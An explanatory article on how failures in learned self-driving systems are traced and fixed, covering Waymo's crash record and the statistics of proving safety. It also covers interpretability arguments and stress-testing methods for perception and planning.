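# Debugging self-driving vehicles: how failures in learned driving systems are found, traced and fixed, and what that has to do with calling them reliable

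## What does it mean to debug a driving system that learned from data?

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does all of the driving within set limits, without a human driver. These limits, called the operational design domain, are the places, roads, speeds and weather in which its maker means it to drive. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, runs such systems as driverless taxis in several American cities. A driver assistance system also steers and brakes, but a human watches the road and stays responsible. Even Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is driver assistance, because although it can handle a whole city trip, it still needs a driver ready to take over at any instant (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026, *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*).

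Both kinds of product rely on neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from examples instead of written rules. Training runs through a very large number of examples and adjusts the network's weights, the numbers inside it, until its outputs come close to the desired ones. When the trained network makes a dangerous mistake on the road, somebody has to debug it, which means locating the fault, explaining it and repairing it. Researchers have given far more attention to testing, which reveals that a fault exists, than to debugging, according to *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shaw, Pennada and colleagues, 2026). How far debugging can go also bears on whether anyone should call a driving system reliable before people can inspect its failures.

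### From the sensors to the brakes

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van into the path of a driverless car. The car has a modular system, which means it consists of separate parts, and people can read and test what each part sends to the others. Autoware, an open-source driving system, is a good guide to what happens in such a car because its public documentation describes what each part sends to the next.

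A driving system first takes in data from its sensors. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes what each type contributes. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses to capture three-dimensional shape, cameras capture colours and the text of signs, and radar measures speed and works through rain and fog. Separate software locates the car on a stored map.

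Perception turns the sensor data into objects, lanes and signals. In Autoware's *Perception component design*, a detector finds the pedestrian in the current frame and assigns her a class, such as "pedestrian", "bicycle" or "unknown". Tracking maintains her identity from frame to frame and estimates her velocity. Prediction adds the paths she may take next, with a probability for each. Perception also produces two cruder outputs, the lidar points that belong to any kind of obstacle and a grid that marks blind spots. The grid marks the road behind the van as a blind spot before she appears, which could justify slowing down before the detector can find her.

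All of this goes to the planner, which chooses the path and speed the vehicle will follow. In Autoware's *Planning*, its output is a trajectory, a sequence of points that each have a position, speed and acceleration. The planner also emits "planning factors", which explain why a module is stopping, slowing or turning the car. Control then converts the trajectory into a target steering angle, speed and acceleration, and an adapter translates those into brake and steering commands for the particular vehicle. Things can go wrong even at this last stage. Autoware's *Control component design* warns that software cannot fully cancel the lag in the vehicle's machinery, especially when speed changes suddenly, as in an emergency stop.

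The chain is also a loop. Shaw and colleagues point out that each part runs hundreds or thousands of times in a single test scenario, and each output affects what the sensors pick up next, so a small early mistake can grow. If the detector labels the pedestrian "unknown" for the first half second, the predictor may expect her to stand still, and the planner will hold its speed. An onlooker would see the car brake late, although the planner responded correctly to the inputs it had. Before an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, its software kept changing its classification of her. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) gives a misread traffic light as another small error that can cascade into a collision.

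Blaming whichever part looks abnormal is therefore risky. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) sorts odd behaviour in a part into four kinds: a source fault, the propagated effect of a fault elsewhere, a compensating response, and an incidental anomaly. In the van scene, the wrong label would be the source fault and the late plan a propagated effect. The violent braking, probably the most conspicuous signal in the recording, would be a correct compensating response.

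An end-to-end model replaces most of this chain with a single network that turns sensor data into a driving path or control commands. Developers train the network as a whole, so an error in the final output adjusts weights all the way back to the camera input. Tesla moved to this design in 2024, when, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez, a single network replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules. Such a model may never produce a label, a velocity or a predicted path for the pedestrian. Any information it holds about her is spread across numbers inside the network, and Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture* gives this lack of an explicit description of the scene as a reason single-network designs are hard to debug.

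Many current designs fall in between. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, found that many systems labelled "end-to-end" keep structured intermediate outputs. The design Waymo describes in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) passes training signals through the whole chain but also produces explicit descriptions of objects and road layout, and separate software checks each proposed path. Engineers disagree about how much of the chain should stay readable.

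### Why there is no faulty line

In an ordinary program, a developer can usually trace a failure to particular lines of code. One standard method compares the lines that run in failing tests with those that run in passing tests. This finds nothing in a typical neural network, because the same arithmetic runs for every image. The code for that arithmetic can be correct while the output is badly wrong, because the error is in the weights, which nobody wrote and where usually no single number stands for "pedestrian". Spinner, Fürst and El-Assady (2024) write in *iNNspector* that in deep learning there is often "no definite connection between an error and its source". Modular systems have the same problem on a smaller scale, since their detectors are mostly neural networks too. Modularity can narrow the search to one network, but the error is still hard to trace within it.

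So the search for a cause has to cover everything that shaped the network or surrounds it. Engineers usually suspect the training data first. *Improving Machine Learning Models for Autonomous Vehicles* (Alavian, Cui and Wang, 2022) describes filtering a detector's results for missed pedestrians at Woven Planet, Toyota's automated driving subsidiary (now Woven by Toyota). The misses were worst for people who took up little of the image. A person half hidden by a van also takes up little of the image. Labels can be at fault too. If annotators tended to skip half-hidden people, the network will have learned to skip them. Even accurate data can teach bad driving, because a model that imitates human drivers will also imitate those who roll through stop signs.

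The training objective is a less obvious place to look. A common objective measures how far the model's path is from the path one human driver took. It treats half a metre of harmless drift the same as half a metre towards a pedestrian. It also allows shortcuts, and Guan and colleagues warn of models that rely on the car's own motion and make too little use of the images. Continuing as before is usually a good guess, but it is a very bad one beside the van.

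The architecture may be unable to capture relations between things in a scene, such as a stopped van and an open door. The fault may also be in an interface, where perception and the planner each work correctly but the message between them omits something important. For example, a box with the class "pedestrian" doesn't indicate whether the person is a child or which way they are facing. The map may lack a new crossing. Finally, every part may work as designed, but the operational design domain should have excluded driving at that speed, or driving at all, on that street at that hour.

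A real crash closely resembles the van scene. On January 23, 2026, an empty Waymo car struck a nine-year-old outside a school in Santa Monica, California, and she reported minor injuries. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report from the US crash investigation board, describes how she got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly between it and a large SUV stopped in front. In a statement quoted by Education Week (2026), Waymo said its system detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, which would mean that detection worked.

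*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), from the road safety regulator NHTSA, opens an inquiry into whether the car drove with appropriate caution so close to a school at drop-off time, and into how Waymo intends its cars to behave there. Braking distance grows with the square of speed. By a rough calculation from Waymo's figures, a car that started from 15 mph and braked equally hard over the same distance would have stopped just short of the child. The limit at the spot was 25 mph, but a 15-mph zone ended about 40 feet away. This doesn't establish a defect, since a slower car would also have reached the spot at a different moment. But investigators could start by asking whether the system detected the child and trace the collision to a speed setting that people chose, rather than to an error in a network.

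### Errors, failure modes and root causes

The Santa Monica crash was a single event, whereas a failure mode is a recurring way of going wrong under describable conditions. Waymo's trouble with school buses is an example. Its cars would slow or stop for a bus with flashing red lights and then drive past it. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six more. In December 2025 Waymo issued a recall, which is a formal notice to NHTSA describing a safety defect and how the company will remedy it. The remedy was a software update. Waymo issued another recall in June 2026, which Miller's *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (2026) connects to cars that drove past ramp closures into construction sites.

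A root cause is the feature of the design, data or operation whose correction would prevent the failure from recurring. A claim about root cause can therefore be tested by correcting the supposed cause and counting the failures that follow. On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Waymo's school bus remedy because most of the incidents came after Waymo said every affected car had the update. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. If NHTSA's count is right, though, the original update cannot have corrected the whole root cause, even if it improved other things.

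### The debugging cycle

Debugging a driving system is a cycle of six steps: noticing the failure, reproducing it, locating the cause, changing something, verifying the change, and watching what happens on the road.

Noticing a failure is often hard. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) studies incidents with Volvo's driverless mining trucks, where an investigation may begin with a ticket that reports little more than an unexpected stop. The time on the ticket can be several minutes late, but automated analysis needs the right few seconds from gigabytes of recordings. Some tickets include a guess at the cause, and a wrong guess can mislead everyone who reads it.

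Engineers reproduce a failure by running the recorded sensor data through the software again, which is called log replay. In its simple form this is an open-loop test, in which the model's choices do not change what happens next. If a new version of the software brakes earlier for the pedestrian, the recording still shows the van approaching at the old speed. The test can therefore show whether the detector now finds the pedestrian, but not whether the car would have stopped. In a closed-loop test, the car's actions change the scene and other road users respond. This requires a simulator, and engineers then have to consider how realistic the simulator is.

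Alavian and colleagues at Woven Planet describe most of a debugging cycle. They saw from overall metrics that their learned planner had many front collisions. They logged a category and a failure count for each of thousands of scenes, sorted the scenes, and found a vehicle ahead in many of the worst ones. They suspected that the training data held too few examples of stopping behind another vehicle, so they added more and retrained the planner. Front collisions fell to about a third of their previous number. This is decent evidence for the hypothesis, but the planner could also have become more cautious everywhere, which a count of front collisions would not reveal. Engineers therefore rerun regression tests after every change to check that whatever used to work still does. Instead of retraining, a company can also add a rule, correct a map or narrow the operational design domain.

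At Waymo, a program called the Critic flags poor driving in the fleet's logs, developers generate better alternatives as training data, and the new version goes through simulation and a safety review before release. A possible weakness is that, by Waymo's own description, the driving software, the simulator and the Critic all derive from the same underlying model, so a gap in what that model represents could plausibly carry over into all three. Waymo also uses feedback from riders and local communities, which does not have that weakness.

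### Three meanings of "inspectable"

A failure is inspectable when people can reconstruct what the system recorded, inferred and did, and test explanations for its behavior. In practice, "inspectable" refers to three properties, and a system can have one without the others.

The weakest is that the event was recorded. Cameras on the car and at the school captured the Santa Monica crash, so investigators can establish who moved where. A log of the system's intermediate outputs would also show what class and velocity the system assigned to the child in each frame.

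In a stronger sense, being able to debug a system means being able to identify the part that failed. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, call this the main advantage of modular systems. If a single network does all the driving, there may be no separate part to identify, even with a perfect recording. People may also disagree about the explanation after the faulty part is found. Seegers and colleagues built a team of AI agents that placed the faulty file among its top three candidates in 10 of 12 truck incidents. Two human experts judged the explanations given with those candidates, and one accepted an explanation in nine cases while the other did so in four.

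In the most demanding sense, debugging requires that people can read the network's internal reasons. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn trained a driving network so that its internal activity is sparse and local, which lets engineers see which regions of the image contributed to a steering or braking command. In the case of the pedestrian by the van, this might show that her part of the image contributed almost nothing, but it would not show why training had produced a network like that.

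Repair does not always require this last kind of access. In the Woven Planet case, the engineers sorted failures, guessed at a cause and tested the guess by retraining, without reading the planner's internal activity. With this approach, they would need more tests to learn whether the new planner responds to the vehicle ahead or to something that usually accompanies one.

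## Why is a good driving record not enough to call a system reliable?

The engineers at Woven Planet judged their repair by counting collisions before and after it. A regulator could judge a whole automated driving system the same way, by counting crashes per mile without investigating their causes. This works well for frequent events but badly for deaths, which are rare per mile even among human drivers.

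### How much a clean record can prove

Suppose a fleet has driven m miles without a death, and let r be its true rate of deaths per mile, which nobody knows. The chance of getting through one mile without a death is 1 − r. If the rate stays constant and each mile is independent of the others, the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − r)^m, which for a very small r is almost exactly e^(−rm). The usual convention is to rule out any value of r that would produce a record this clean less than 5% of the time. Setting e^(−rm) equal to 0.05 and solving for r gives the 95% upper limit:

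r = −ln(0.05)/m ≈ 3/m

A record of no deaths in 100 million miles only rules out rates above 3 deaths per 100 million miles. That is nearly three times the rate for human drivers, so a fleet with this record could still be much more dangerous than people.

In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles self-driving cars would have to cover to show that they are as safe as human drivers. They used a US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, and dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries are more frequent, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough.

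If a death occurs during the test, the test can continue but must run longer. After k deaths, the upper limit on the death rate is the rate at which a fleet would have k or fewer deaths in the same test only 5% of the time.

| Deaths so far | 95% upper limit on the rate | Miles needed to rule out 1.09 deaths per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/m | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74/m | 435 million |
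| 2 | 6.30/m | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.75/m | 711 million |
| 10 | 16.96/m | 1.56 billion |

The number of deaths to expect during the test depends on how safe the fleet really is. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet only 20% safer than human drivers would need to drive about 5 billion miles to have an even chance of passing, and 11 billion to have an 80% chance.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes such estimates for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small counts. The error is small at 5 billion miles, because the fleet would have had about 43 deaths, but it is large for a much safer fleet. If the fleet is 80% safer than people, Kalra and Paddock's formula gives about 177 million miles, which can't be right, since even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million. An exact calculation gives such a fleet a better than 80% chance of passing at about 580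 million miles. So the often-repeated requirement of billions of miles applies to a system slightly safer than people, and a far safer system could be shown to be safer in fewer miles.

### What Waymo's record establishes

Waymo publishes its crash counts and mileage, which reached 271.3 million driverless miles at the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with police-reported crashes on surface streets in the same areas, giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. That is roughly 180 crashes, compared with about 1,020 expected at the human rate. Chance cannot explain a gap this large, since even the top of the 95% interval for Waymo's rate, about 0.78, is only about a fifth of the human figure.

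The human figure is the less certain of the two. Police never hear of about a third of injury crashes, so Waymo adjusts the human rate upwards. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%. The human rate also includes drunk and exhausted drivers and people in older cars, so the 82% reduction is relative to today's traffic. The reduction relative to a sober, attentive driver in a new car would presumably be smaller, but nobody has good enough mileage data on such drivers to calculate it.

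Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, raised another complaint in an interview for *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026). He said that about half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without passengers, so there are fewer people in the car to hurt. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, not only people in its own car. It adds that airbags deploy even in an empty Waymo, and that crashes with an airbag deployment fell by the same 82%. This seems to answer most of the complaint.

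IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) is an independent check from a safety institute funded by American insurers. It covers about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. Its researchers read the crash reports, removed duplicates and trivial scrapes, and kept the crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer of these than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The injury result looks solid. Outsiders cannot calculate a rate for other companies, because federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo volunteers its mileage.

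Crashes with a serious injury or a death are rarer, but the gap between Waymo and human drivers is still clear. Waymo had about three such crashes, while the human rate predicts about 58. With three crashes, the upper limit on Waymo's rate is 0.029 per million miles, about a seventh of the human rate of 0.21.

The comparison is different for deaths alone. In January 2026 Zipper reported two deaths in crashes involving Waymo cars over about 127 million miles. Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at Berkeley, pointed out that this rate was worse than the average American driver's one death per 80 million miles. By late August the count was three, according to Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026). The third seems to be a death in Dallas that month, which CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* describes. An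 SUV hit a pedestrian, who then collided with a Waymo that, according to the company, had slowed to about 5 mph.

If that is right, the record to June still contains two deaths, now over 271.3 million miles, or 0.74 per 100 million miles. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, gives the current national rate as 1.20. The same two deaths made Waymo look worse than average in January and better in June. Neither comparison is strong evidence. The 95% interval around 0.74 runs from about 0.09 to 2.7, so the death rate for Waymo's cars could be less than a tenth of the national average or about twice as high.

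The national rate includes every death, whoever caused it, so Waymo's count has to as well, even though neither Zipper nor Westword found a death for which Waymo was to blame. Counting zero deaths would lower the upper limit to 1.10, just under the national rate. When two cars collide and someone dies, the national rate counts one death over both cars' miles, while the calculation for Waymo counts it over Waymo's miles alone, which makes Waymo look worse than it is. The national rate also includes fast rural roads that Waymo's cars rarely use, which has the opposite effect. Waymo accepts that it has driven too few miles to draw a conclusion about deaths, and Koopman estimates that the comparison will become clear at around 2 billion miles.

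### What an average hides

The derivation of the 3/m limit assumes that the rate is constant and that miles are independent. Neither assumption holds for a fleet of cars that share software, and even if both did, the average would omit some information.

A good driving record can hide, for example, a failure confined to a rare situation. If Waymo's cars had met an unusual arrangement of traffic once every five million miles and injured someone half the time, the whole record would have included about 27 more injury crashes, and the headline reduction would have been 80% instead of 82%. Yet a pedestrian caught in that situation would have had a 50% chance of being injured. An injury rate also excludes failures that have not yet hurt anyone, so an illegal pass of a stopped school bus counts only if someone is injured.

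An overall crash rate can hide large differences between types of crash. By Waymo's own figures, its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, which make up nearly half of its injury crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes serious enough to injure someone or set off an airbag, and other drivers had caused most of them. When Waymo's driving did look questionable, the car had usually stopped in the wrong place or for too long. In Scottsdale, Arizona, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which braked hard, ran over his foot and then stayed on it for more than eight minutes. Stopping after a collision is usually right, but an overall crash rate would not reveal that a car might do so with a wheel on someone's foot.

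Dividing the record into smaller pieces helps only when each piece has enough data. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars had no serious crashes in 8.6 million miles, shown in its tables as a 100% reduction. The human rate there is 0.22 per million miles, so a fleet that matched local drivers would average about two serious crashes over that distance and have none about 15% of the time. The upper limit, 3/8.6, is 0.35 per million, well above the human rate. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, an analysis of Waymo's first 56.7 million miles, found no significant increase in any of 11 crash types. This is reassuring for the common types, but the analysis could easily miss a real increase in a type with very few crashes.

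Software updates are a deeper problem because many versions of the driving system drove the 271.3 million miles, and retraining can change a network's behaviour in situations its developers didn't intend to affect. Koopman thinks companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update. Waymo answers that researchers routinely pool data from different versions and even different manufacturers when they study features such as automatic emergency braking, and that splitting the data would weaken the statistics.

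How long it would take to rebuild the record after a reset depends on the kind of harm. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) put the total at just over 220 million miles at the end of March, so the fleet covered about 50 million miles in the next three months, or nearly 4 million a week. A new release with no serious crashes would beat the human rate after about 14 million miles, which is less than four weeks, so Koopman's demand looks quite practical for that kind of harm. For deaths, the release would need 250 million miles even if nobody died. That would take over a year at the same pace, and the company would probably have replaced the release by then. Koopman's earlier estimate, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, was about 300 million miles without a death, and he noted that even this assumed updates never introduce a new defect.

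A good record in one place may also not carry over to another. Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's transport technology centre, told Zipper that Waymo's cars had mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 mph or less. Risk can vary a good deal even within one city. According to Scanlon and colleagues, Waymo's first driverless miles in San Francisco were in areas with fewer crashes than the county average, while its later commercial service drove where the expected human crash rate was over 30% above that average. Waymo can adjust the human crash rate in its comparison for such differences, but it can't adjust for conditions its cars have not met. The cities in its published comparison get no appreciable snow, but Denver does, and Westword reported in August that Waymo planned to open to riders there before the end of the year.

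Finally, cars that run the same software share its faults, whereas one human driver's tiredness does not make thousands of others tired at the same moment. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) on the Santa Monica crash estimates that 3,067 vehicles carried the same generation of Waymo's system. When a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights in December 2025, many of Waymo's cars froze and blocked major intersections. If every car reacts to a new event in the same way, thousands of cars meeting it are closer to one test than to thousands. A clean record from before the first such event provides very little evidence of how the fleet will handle it, and the 3/m limit will look more reassuring than it should because it treats every mile as a separate trial.

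### The case for inspecting causes

A crash count supports a forecast only if future software, streets and traffic resemble those of the past. Knowing what causes the crashes can support a forecast even when conditions change. If engineers know only that the cars hit a pedestrian half hidden by a van once in 50 million miles, they can't tell whether the cars will do worse in a new city with more parked vans, or whether the next software release will do better. If they also know that the detector misses people who look small in the image, as happened at Woven Planet, they can predict that it will miss small children further away. They can test this prediction on recorded scenes, without anyone getting hurt, and test it again after retraining the detector.

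The argument for inspectability is roughly that calling a driving system reliable means predicting how it will behave, including in situations it has rarely or never met. Crash counts cannot support that prediction for rare harms, new places or new software, but knowing what causes the system's failures can. By this argument, nobody should call the system reliable until people can inspect its failures.

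The premises show that inspection provides evidence that a driving record lacks, but they don't support the stronger conclusion that nothing else could provide it. Thousands of staged scenes in a simulator might provide it, and so might a separate safeguard. Waymo argues that people cannot trust a black box, meaning a system whose reasons nobody can see, and regards its separate check on every planned path as essential for driverless service. But that check is also built with AI, and it judges the path rather than the reasons for it. It could block a dangerous turn that no engineer can explain, which makes it partly a substitute for inspection. Inspection also has to start from a failure, and engineers have none to inspect if a fault has never appeared on the road or in a test.

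### Medicines, human drivers and false explanations

The philosopher Alex London criticised the general demand for explanations in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and it is still uncertain how lithium steadies mood. London argues that when knowledge of causes is patchy, explaining a result can matter less than being able to produce and check it. A rule that favoured explainable systems over more accurate ones could lead to deaths. By the same reasoning, a fleet with 82% fewer injury crashes would have earned trust through its results, as a drug does.

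The best reply to London's argument is that a drug stays the same after its trial, while a driverless car may be running different software next month. Drugs also don't usually fail in every patient at once, as a fleet of cars can in a power cut. But these differences don't make a case for inspection in general. Drugs, too, reach new kinds of patients and turn out to have rare side effects that the trials were too small to catch. Regulators deal with this largely by watching for harm and withdrawing the drug if necessary. A driving company could do much the same by releasing each update to a few cars first and counting harms again. Waymo's fleet is large enough to make that practical for injuries. London's argument is weakest for deaths and for sudden failures across a whole fleet, where the harm may come before counting can give any warning.

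Nobody can examine a human driver's brain to find out why they missed a cyclist, and the driver's own explanation may be sincere but wrong. States still license people to drive after a short test. A driverless car is already easier to inspect in one respect, because it records what its sensors detected.

A driving test and a few years without a crash are weaker evidence for a machine than for a person, because people have long experience of how other people fail. Kalra and Paddock list drink, distraction and fatigue as factors in 41%, 10% and 2.5% of fatal crashes, and lawmakers and road designers take account of them. A driving test relies on this shared background, since someone who can handle a junction in daylight will probably recognise a fire engine too. That inference is much less safe for a learned system. Liu estimates that about 95% of the situations in which autonomous vehicles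 crash or have to hand over control are routine for humans. But this doesn't show that the missing evidence has to come from inspecting the system, and waiting for inspection could do harm. Road crashes killed 39,345 people in the United States in 2024, and an opaque system might have prevented some of those deaths if it hadn't been kept off the road until engineers could explain its failures.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin raises a different worry, about explanations that a second method produces for a network after the fact. Such an explanation cannot match the network everywhere, because if it did, people could use the explanation and discard the network. It must therefore be wrong in some cases, and people may not know which ones. A heat map can show that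 a driving network responded to the part of an image containing a pedestrian without showing how the network used that part. Engineers who trust the map might fix the wrong thing and then feel more confident that the system is safe.

Engineers can treat each explanation as a guess and test it. If the explanation is that the network brakes for a pedestrian, they can remove her from the scene and see whether it still brakes. This helps, but tests cover only the scenes someone thought to try, and two different explanations can pass all of them. Rudin prefers models that people can read from the start. This may be feasible for planning a path, but it is much harder for interpreting camera images, and even a planner with perfectly readable rules depends on those images.

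## How do developers find failures before the public meets them?

Developers may test a new version of a driving network on millions of recorded and simulated scenes before releasing it. The hard part is often choosing scenes that could expose a fault, or spotting the fault among many good results. Developers use some methods that start from mistakes the network has already made and others that search for new ones.

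### Grouping errors

Suppose a detector is tested on 10,000 images, each containing one pedestrian, and misses 300 of them, for an accuracy of 97%. In 100 of the images, taken at dusk, a vehicle half hides the pedestrian, and the detector misses 60. Its miss rate is 60% on those images and about 2.4% on the rest, but the overall accuracy doesn't show this difference. Eliminating all 60 misses would raise accuracy only to 97.6%, and eliminating 60 misses among the easier images would raise it by the same amount.

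If someone had labelled every image for dusk and for half-hidden people, engineers could find the group by sorting. Usually nobody has labelled the condition that turns out to matter. Error clustering tries to find it anyway, by putting similar mistakes together and letting a person work out what they share. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, developed a version with IEE, a company that makes sensing systems for car interiors. It works as follows:

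1. For each misjudged image, a program calculates how much every neuron in a given layer contributed to the wrong answer. The result is a grid of numbers called a heatmap.
2. The program measures how far apart each pair of heatmaps is.
3. It merges the closest images into groups and the closest groups into larger ones, and settles on the number of groups beyond which further splitting gains little.
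4. An engineer looks at a few images from each group and tries to name the shared condition.

The method uses inner layers because they tend to be unaffected by irrelevant details such as the background. In the experiments, each network misjudged between 506 and 5,371 images. These fell into 11 to 20 groups for each network, so the engineer had far less to look at.

One of the networks used images of a driver's eye to judge which of eight directions the driver was looking in. In some groups of misclassified images, the pupil was barely visible. In others, the gaze was close to the border between two directions. Another group showed eyes looking straight ahead, but the network had no label for that direction, so every answer it could give was wrong. More training images may help with the borderline cases, but the network needs a ninth label for eyes looking straight ahead. A plain error count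 would not have distinguished these two problems.

Fahmy and colleagues call these groups "root cause clusters", which slightly overstates what they show. A group of errors only points to a cause if the condition they share is rarer among the images the network got right. Suppose 60 of the 300 missed pedestrians had appeared at dusk, and 2,000 of the 10,000 test images also showed dusk. Dusk would then account for a fifth of both the misses and the images, so there would be no reason to suspect it. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Automated Debugging and Repair* (Fahmy, 2023) partly addresses this problem with a method that describes a group as a range of simulator settings, such as head angles. Engineers can then generate new images within that range and check whether the network does worse there.

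### Changing one thing at a time

Engineers can also use generated images for a more direct experiment, changing one factor in a scene and keeping the rest fixed. If the network's answer changes, that factor must be responsible. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) presents software for such experiments. The user supplies three-dimensional models of objects and surroundings and chooses what may vary, such as viewing angle, distance, background or lighting. The software picks combinations, renders each as an image, runs the network on it and shows where the network failed.

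In their best example, a standard image classifier recognised a coffee mug less often when its inside was visible. The researchers noticed that mugs in the training photographs usually had coffee in them, and guessed that the classifier was partly relying on the coffee. They rendered the same mug from the same viewpoints with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee. The classifier gave the same answer for every liquid in only 20.7% of viewpoints, and it was most likely to answer "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee. One researcher got from the guess to this result in less than a day. Engineers could test a pedestrian detector in the same way, by rendering the same person on the same street with and without an umbrella.

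Changing one factor at a time will miss failures that occur only when two factors change together. The classifier was generally very good at recognising an orange at double size, but it failed at that size against one sunlit mountain background. To find this failure, the researchers had to vary size and background together. The number of combinations grows quickly as factors are added, and ten factors with five settings each give almost ten million scenes.

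Engineers also need to know whether a failure in a rendered image would happen with a real camera. Leclerc and colleagues recreated some of their simulated scenes in a real room and photographed them. For each object, they chose five scenes that the classifier had got right in simulation and five that it had got wrong. Its results on the photographs matched those in simulation 85% of the time, compared with about half expected by chance. This is encouraging, but the objects were household items in a studio, and agreement tended to be lower for metal ones such as a hammer and a drill. Cars are mostly metal and glass, so agreement might also be lower for rendered traffic.

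### Searching for likely failures

When there are too many combinations to try, a program can search for the ones that cause failures. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable way to make a system fail, because engineers learn very little from improbable failures, such as those caused by deleting most of a perception system's sensor data.

Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022), in *How Do We Fail?*, applied it to perception from lidar. They treat the test as a game in which an opponent disturbs the sensor data one frame at a time. Formally it is a Markov decision process, a standard description of choices made in sequence:

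- The state is the perception system's current estimate of where the surrounding vehicles are and where they will go.
- The action is a random seed that fixes the next disturbance, such as which lidar points the rain removes or shifts.
- The reward is log p(a) for each step before a failure, where p(a) is the probability of the chosen disturbance. It is 0 once perception fails, and a large penalty, −α, if the recording ends without a failure.

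Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so if the disturbances are independent, the sequence with the highest total reward is the most probable one that ends in failure. The program looks for it with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many sequences and more often tries those whose first steps have led to high rewards so far.

In a small experiment, each lidar point on one chosen vehicle had a 10% chance of disappearing, independently of the others. The probability of losing a particular n of the m points is then 0.1^n × 0.9^(m−n), so each additional missing point makes the pattern nine times less probable. The search found that removing 15 points at a single moment was enough to make the detector report that the vehicle was facing almost exactly backwards, and the predictor then forecast that it would drive the wrong way. A competing method,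 which attacked the detector frame by frame, removed 112 points.

The main study used 123 scenes of 20 seconds each, all recorded in clear weather, and added rain with a physical model of how drops scatter laser light. It counted a failure when the perception system lost track of a vehicle, placed it more than 2 metres from its true position, or predicted its path badly. A path prediction was bad if even the closest of the system's five most confident predictions ended more than 15 metres from where the vehicle actually ended up. The figures are the share of scenes in which each search found a failure.

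| Search | Heavy rain (20–40 mm per hour) | Lighter rain (5–15 mm per hour) | Lighter rain, prediction failures only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive stress testing | 51.2% | 31.7% | 29.3% |
| Random search | 25.1% | 22.1% | 21.9% |

These figures show how much better a guided search does than a random one. They are not failure rates in rain, because the program had up to 2,000 attempts at breaking each scene. Both searches had the same number of attempts, but the guided one took 90 minutes per scene and the random one 60, so the comparison slightly overstates the guided search's advantage. The frame-by-frame method found failures in 69% of scenes, but by removing many more points from individual vehicles, which real weather is unlikely to do. It found no prediction failures.

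In one scene, the car is waiting at a traffic light when the vehicle to its left pulls away straight ahead. With the added rain, the perception system wrongly detects that vehicle as turning across the car's path. A real car might brake hard needlessly, but Delecki and colleagues can't say whether it would, because they tested perception on recordings, with no planner to respond.

### High scores that still end in a crash

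Another approach is to start at the planner and search for the smallest perception errors that cause a crash. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023), Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues at the British company Five AI ran this search in a driving simulator with two planners and five traffic situations.

In the first phase of the search, the program hides one other vehicle at a time from the planner for the whole run and records which omissions cause a collision. It then repeatedly halves the search interval to find the shortest disappearance that still causes a collision. In the second phase, it makes random changes, restoring some of the missing detections and adding small errors in position and angle. It keeps a change only if the perception score goes up and the car still crashes.

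In a left turn across traffic, the search ended with one missed detection, 389 correct ones and an average position error of 6 centimetres. The perception score was 0.98 out of 1, yet the car still hit the other vehicle. Most of the errors the search found scored better than 99% of a leading detector's results on real driving data. The score averages over every vehicle and every moment, but a crash may depend on one vehicle during the last second or two, so a perception system could comfortably beat its target score and still pass the planner a dangerous error.

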